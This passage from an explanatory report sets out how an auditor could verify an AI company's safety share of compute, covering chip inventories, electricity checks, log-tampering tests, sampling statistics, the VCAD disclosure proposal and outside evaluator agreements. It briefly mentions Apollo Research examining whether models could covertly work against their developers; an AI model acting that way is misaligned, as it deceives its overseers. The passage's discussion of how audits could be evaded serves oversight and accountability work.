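- Projects that help both safety and capabilities go on a separate list, with their hours.
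- Where the company converts between chips, an A100-hour is 312/989 of an H100-hour.

The company gives the auditor a dated copy of its project lists. If it later moves a project from one list to another, it reports the share under both the old and new lists.

### Counting the chips and the hours

The auditor next lists every server the company owns or rents, using serial numbers to match purchase invoices, lease contracts and the data centre's own records of what stands in which rack. The auditor has to check in both directions, from invoices to racks to see whether the chips exist, and from racks to invoices to see whether the list leaves any out. Suppliers and cloud providers can confirm directly what they sold or rented to the company.

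If the chip inventory omits a data centre, no later step in the audit can make up for it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking AI work under a treaty between rival states, fails if a state can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about, and it leaves that problem out of scope. An auditor of one company has an easier job, because the company would also have to hide the data centre from its lenders and landlords and keep it out of its tax accounts. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify today or soon, partly because compute is measurable and only a few companies have large amounts of it.

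Suppose the example company rents its A100s and owns its H100s. The auditor counts 2,400 A100s and 5,100 H100s, multiplies by the 168 hours in a week, and compares the result with the company's own records.

| | A100 | H100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips counted | 2,400 | 5,100 | 7,500 |
| GPU-hours available | 403,200 | 856,800 | 1,260,000 |
| Jobs in the scheduler log | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
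| Idle, from the company's monitoring | 0 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Gap | 3,200 | 6,800 | 10,000 |

### Explaining the gap

The 0.8 percent gap is small, but the auditor still has to explain it. Repair tickets might show that five eight-GPU A100 servers were out of service for 80 hours, which accounts for the 3,200 missing A100 GPU-hours. Delivery records might show that ten new eight-GPU H100 servers joined the cluster 85 hours into the week, which accounts for the 6,800 missing H100 GPU-hours. Both amounts should be counted as idle, which lowers safety's share of all the GPU-hours the company held from 16 to 15.9 percent. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs that never reported to the scheduler would have left a gap of 168,000 GPU-hours for the week.

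The cloud provider's bill should show 403,200 A100-hours, or 400,000 if the provider gave a credit for the broken servers. No bill covers the H100s, so the auditor has to rely on electricity use for those. Suppose a working H100 draws 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, an idle H100 draws 0.3, and a working A100 draws 0.7 (all three figures are invented). The week's electricity use should then be 720,000 kilowatt-hours for the H100 jobs, 280,000 for the A100 jobs and 75,000 for the idle H100s, or 1,075,000 in all.

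If the company had secretly run jobs on all the H100s it reported as idle, the meter would read 225,000 kilowatt-hours higher, a 21 percent difference that would be too large to miss. Smaller amounts are harder to detect. An auditor who can predict consumption only to within 5 percent, about 54,000 kilowatt-hours, could overlook about 60,000 H100-hours of work reported as idle time. If those hours were included in the total, the safety share would be 18.9 percent.

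### Testing who can change the log

A sample from an altered log is unreliable, so the auditor should find out who can edit the log before sampling any jobs. As soon as the week ends, the company sends the auditor a copy of the log, or its hash if the contents are too sensitive. The auditor then lists the people with administrator rights, watches an ordinary user try to relabel a finished job, which should fail, and checks that an administrator's edit leaves a trace. The audit file includes the list of edits made since the week began.

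The auditor should also ask the administrators in private whether anyone has told them to relabel jobs. Their answers are useful only if they can talk without fear. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an administrator at any company who has read the story may hesitate to tell an auditor about a relabeled training run.

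### Drawing the jobs

The company's safety jobs total 200,000 GPU-hours, and the auditor can't review every job. The usual solution is a sampling method from financial auditing, where auditors pick individual dollars at random and examine the invoice each one belongs to. Here the auditor picks GPU-hours at random and examines the job each one belongs to. The list below puts the jobs in a fixed order with a running total of GPU-hours.

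| Job | GPU-hours | Hours numbered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 1 to 640 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 641 to 10,640 |
| 3 | 50 | 10,641 to 10,690 |
| and so on | | up to 200,000 |

Each job's chance of selection is proportional to its size. If the random number is 7,312, the auditor selects job 2 and reads its script, data, project documents and anything else that shows its purpose.

Suppose the 200,000 hours consist of ten training jobs of 10,000 hours each and 2,000 small tests of 50 hours each. An auditor who picked 59 jobs with equal chances would miss all ten large ones about three times in four. If the auditor instead made 59 draws with each job's chance proportional to its GPU-hours, about half the draws would land on large jobs, and the auditor would have less than a 5 percent chance of missing any given one. A job drawn three times counts three times but needs reading only once, so the auditor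 would read about 39 different jobs.

If a fraction p of the safety hours is mislabeled, one draw finds a correct label with probability 1 − p, and n draws all find correct labels with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 5 percent and n = 59, that is 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent. So if 59 draws turn up no wrong label, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 5 percent of the hours are mislabeled. In general, if n draws turn up no wrong label, the upper limit on the mislabeled fraction at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

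| Draws | Most that could be mislabeled, no errors found | Effect on the claimed 20% | Most that could be mislabeled, one error found | Effect on the claimed 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.9 points | 14.9% | 3.0 points |
| 59 | 5.0% | 1.0 point | 7.8% | 1.6 points |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.2 points | 1.6% | 0.3 points |

If 59 sampled draws contain no errors, at most about 10,000 of the 200,000 hours are wrong, and the safety share could be as low as 19 percent. With only 30 clean draws, up to 19,000 hours could be wrong, and the share could be as low as 18.1 percent. With little extra work, the auditor can narrow this range by reading all ten large jobs and then making 59 draws from the small ones. Errors could then remain only in the 100,000 hours of small tests, and if those draws are also clean, the safety share could be overstated by at most about half a percentage point.

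These limits are in GPU-hours. If the 10,000 wrong hours were all on H100s, they would be 11 percent of the safety work in H100-equivalents, and the safety share in that unit would fall from 12.5 to 11.1 percent. A company that publishes its share in H100-equivalents needs a sample drawn in that unit.

This arithmetic assumes that the company cannot influence which jobs the auditor draws. If the company picks the random numbers, or learns them before it hands over the log, it can fix the records for the chosen jobs and leave the rest unchanged. The auditor should therefore generate the numbers after receiving the log or its hash, preferably from a public source such as a lottery drawn that evening.

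It also assumes that the examiner recognises every wrong label, which is harder to arrange. After 59 clean draws, an examiner who catches only 70 percent of wrong labels can rule out only mislabeled shares above 7.1 percent. For one who catches half, the limit is 9.9 percent, about the same as for a perfect examiner with 30 draws. More draws don't help if the examiner always misses a certain kind of wrong label. If nobody on the audit team understands reinforcement learning well enough to see that a "safety" environment would also make a model better at coding, the team will miss that wrong label whether it makes 59 draws or 299.

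### Recomputing the share

If the sample is clean, at least about 190,000 of the safety hours have the right label. The scheduled total is at most about 1,060,000 hours if 60,000 hours of work could have passed as idle. The safety share is then at least about 18 percent of scheduled GPU-hours. This is not a 95 percent confidence limit, because it combines a statistical allowance for the labels with a judgement about the electricity reading.

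Suppose instead that three of the 59 draws had wrong labels. The best estimate is then that 5.1 percent of the safety hours are mislabeled and the share is 19 percent, though the share could be as low as 17.5 percent before any allowance for hidden work. The auditor should also check where the errors came from, because three wrong labels from one team are a reason to read all of that team's jobs.

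Mixed projects need separate treatment because the examiner may know what a job did and still not know whether to count it as safety or capabilities. If nine of the 59 draws were jobs that serve both, about 15 percent of the safety hours are probably mixed. The safety share is then best reported as a range, from about 17 percent without those hours to 20 percent with them.

This procedure doesn't look for safety jobs under other labels, because a company that wants a high share has a strong incentive to find them itself. The auditor can test each job the company adds.

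### The proposal for regular disclosures

The idea of measuring compute closely enough for outsiders to check is older than the argument about slowing AI down. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, examines ways developers could make claims that others can verify. It recommends that one or more AI labs estimate the computing power used in a single project in great detail and report on whether others could adopt the method. Brundage is also the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026).

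Verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD) would extend the measurement from one project to a whole company and make it continuous. In the design by Dean and Larsen, the company logs every workload with its GPU-hours, chip type, time window and other fields that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | User recorded as | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets; links to the jobs and agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
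| Serving customers | Customer's key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, whether the results feed into training |
| Internal use of models | Key | Model, tokens, transcript, whether the results feed into training, links to research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens, transcript, link to the work it monitors |

The company leaves out the transcript where it has promised not to retain the data.

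The company then sorts the hours into categories. Dean and Larsen define five: serving customers, safeguard classifiers (monitors that check for misuse), internal inference, capabilities research and non-capabilities research. Their example disclosure has a line for idle compute but none for internal inference. They divide internal inference into capabilities and safety, which suggests that it is counted in the two research lines. Customer traffic that the company later trains on counts as capabilities, so the example company's capabilities total is 66 percent, not 64. In their illustration of a slowdown, that total drops to 20 percent, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and non-capabilities research from 4 to 11.

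Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. It would include the split, the conversion ratios, the 30 or so sampled project descriptions, an explanation of the method, a list of possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimate of the error rate.

If 30 draws from a category turn up no errors, up to 9.5 percent of the category could still be wrong, which is only 0.4 points of all compute if the category holds 4 percent. But the public would see project descriptions, not scripts and data. An honestly described project can contain one large run that belongs in another category, so a reader who finds nothing wrong with 30 descriptions has learned less than an auditor who has read 30 jobs.

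In their fourth and last step, which they describe in a single sentence, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. That step would have to include most of the work described above, from the chip count to the sample.

### Where an error of 6 percent could come from

Dean and Larsen's error figure of about 6 percent assumes auditing measures beyond this baseline. One way to judge that figure is by how much of the 6 points ordinary tests would use up.

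In the example disclosure, a company could hide capabilities research under serving customers (19 percent of compute), safeguard classifiers (4 percent), non-capabilities research (4 percent) or idle time (7 percent), which total 34 percent. An auditor could draw GPU-hours at random from these four categories and check each one, using power readings for the idle hours. If 59 draws all came back clean, the auditor could conclude with 95 percent confidence that hidden capabilities research made up at most 5 percent of those hours, or 1.7 percent of the company's compute. With 30 clean draws, the limit would be 3.2 percent of the company's compute.

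With 59 draws, sampling uses 1.7 of the 6 points. The remaining 4.3 have to cover wrong labels that the examiner misses and compute that never appears in the log, such as models rented from a competitor. If the examiner recognises only half the wrong labels, the 1.7 points double to 3.4, leaving 2.6 for compute outside the log. Sampling can't show whether that is enough. The 6 percent is therefore plausible for the part of the problem that auditors already know how to handle, but depends on judgement for the rest.

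Nobody appears to have published a trial of VCAD, which appeared only in mid-November 2026. Dean and Larsen wrote that they had published it quickly because the matter was urgent, and that they hoped others would help make it workable. In August, the AI Futures Project had asked for pilots, including of a minimum of 5 to 20 percent of compute for safety, partly to work out exactly what companies would have to publish. It also suggested testing the verification without enforcing any minimum. That would be cheaper, and one company could do it on a single cluster for a month.

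Audited compute figures would also be useful outside the debate about safety shares. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's AI research had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would also have had a strong reason to increase its research compute, and that allowing for this brings AI's part below 50 percent. He uses a model by fellow LessWrong author Ryan Greenblatt that multiplies labor to the power 0.55 by compute to the power 0.45, so doubling compute alone raises progress by 37 percent. A reader can't choose between the two estimates without knowing how much research compute the company used.

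### Cost, secrecy, small auditors and disputed categories

Checking the sample takes less work than the size of these companies suggests, because the number of draws doesn't depend on the number of GPU-hours. Fifty-nine clean draws give the same 5 percent limit for 200,000 hours as for 200 million. If reading a job takes two hours, 59 jobs take one person about three weeks. Fortnightly reports could use smaller samples and pool them. Thirty clean draws in each of six reports make 180, which limits mislabeling over the twelve weeks to about 1.7 percent, provided the reports cover similar amounts of compute. Most of the work is in keeping the log, especially the links between agents and the jobs they start, and in tracing every rented machine.

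Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A competitor could learn most of what it wants to know from a log with code, datasets and chip counts. One answer is to show the details to the auditor but not the public. Lifland regards public disclosure as desirable but less necessary than verification, so a company could give its full split to an auditor or a regulator alone. The AI Futures Project also points out that an AI model can read the logs and then have its memory wiped, which is impossible with a human auditor. In the longer run, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers it possible to verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme it describes uses purpose-built verification hardware, plus a data centre that both sides have checked and that can run computations without revealing their contents. A company and an auditor under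 a confidentiality contract probably don't need such strong measures, though states that distrust each other do.

Evaluators of AI companies are mostly small nonprofits, as CNBC reports, and nobody has settled who should pay them. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told the network. But counting chips, confirming invoices and testing access rights are ordinary work for a large accounting firm. Only reading the sampled jobs requires people who understand AI research, and a small group could handle a few dozen jobs per report. Dividing the work this way would also make it harder for the company to pressure both the firm and the research group.

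For disputed categories, the AI Futures Project proposes a law requiring companies to devote, say, 25 percent of their compute to "transparent" research. Auditors would check only that a company had published the code and results, so they would not have to judge what counts as safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost, and its competitors would get the benefit. Researchers might avoid using the company's newest code and models in work they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant, so the Project would let them ask the auditors for exceptions. The requirement would start at about 5 percent, low enough to tolerate even if all of it went to capabilities.

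Publishing the work is a good answer when a company can do so, but it doesn't help with past claims or with research on how to break a model's safeguards, which is dangerous to publish. In those cases, the practical option is to report a range, from the share without the mixed projects to the share with them.

### Who has agreed to let outsiders check

None of the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside groups on 16 November 2026 covers how the company divides its compute. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will review the tests OpenAI runs on models after training. The newsletter writer thezvi observes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which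 include the 2023 promise of 20 percent.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors get model checkpoints, source code, training data and talks with the engineers responsible, which a compute auditor would need to judge what a job was for. But Apollo may look only at models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Under the same terms, OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, though not simply because it is unfavourable. An auditor who can see only an agreed part of the log can't show that the total is complete.

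Contact with staff is limited too. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive talk. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages probably include refused requests for compute. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

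Anthropic's plans come closer to an audit of a safety share than anything OpenAI has announced. The company intends to bring in evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor metrics that include compute allocation. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, describes the July figures as a snapshot of how Anthropic used all its computing resources, so the company may already have the figures an evaluator would need to state safety's share of total compute as well as of research compute. However, monitoring the figures would not verify them, and Anthropic has not described a procedure for recounting the hours.

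Anthropic's first evaluator has other business with the company, a problem that financial auditors would recognise. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture and will pay for the work, and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Judging by the first months, thezvi thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is giving evaluators full employee-like access, since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

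The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't fill the gap. It is voluntary and 308 words long, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry*. It asks companies to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, and encourages them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Press accounts of the accord don't mention dividing compute, and OpenAI presents its four agreements as support for its commitments under it. A company can therefore evidently claim to honour the accord without producing any GPU-hour figures.

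Federal bills leave a similar gap. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies have no duty to disclose most information about how they automate their research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. As they describe these duties, neither would require a company to report how it splits its compute between safety and other work.

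Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, which could be done without a new law. But thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for that statute separate from its own safety policy, and reads this as one submission for the law and another "for real". An auditor of a compute figure in such a document should therefore ask for the compute split that managers use to plan next quarter's chips, and reconcile it with the published figure.
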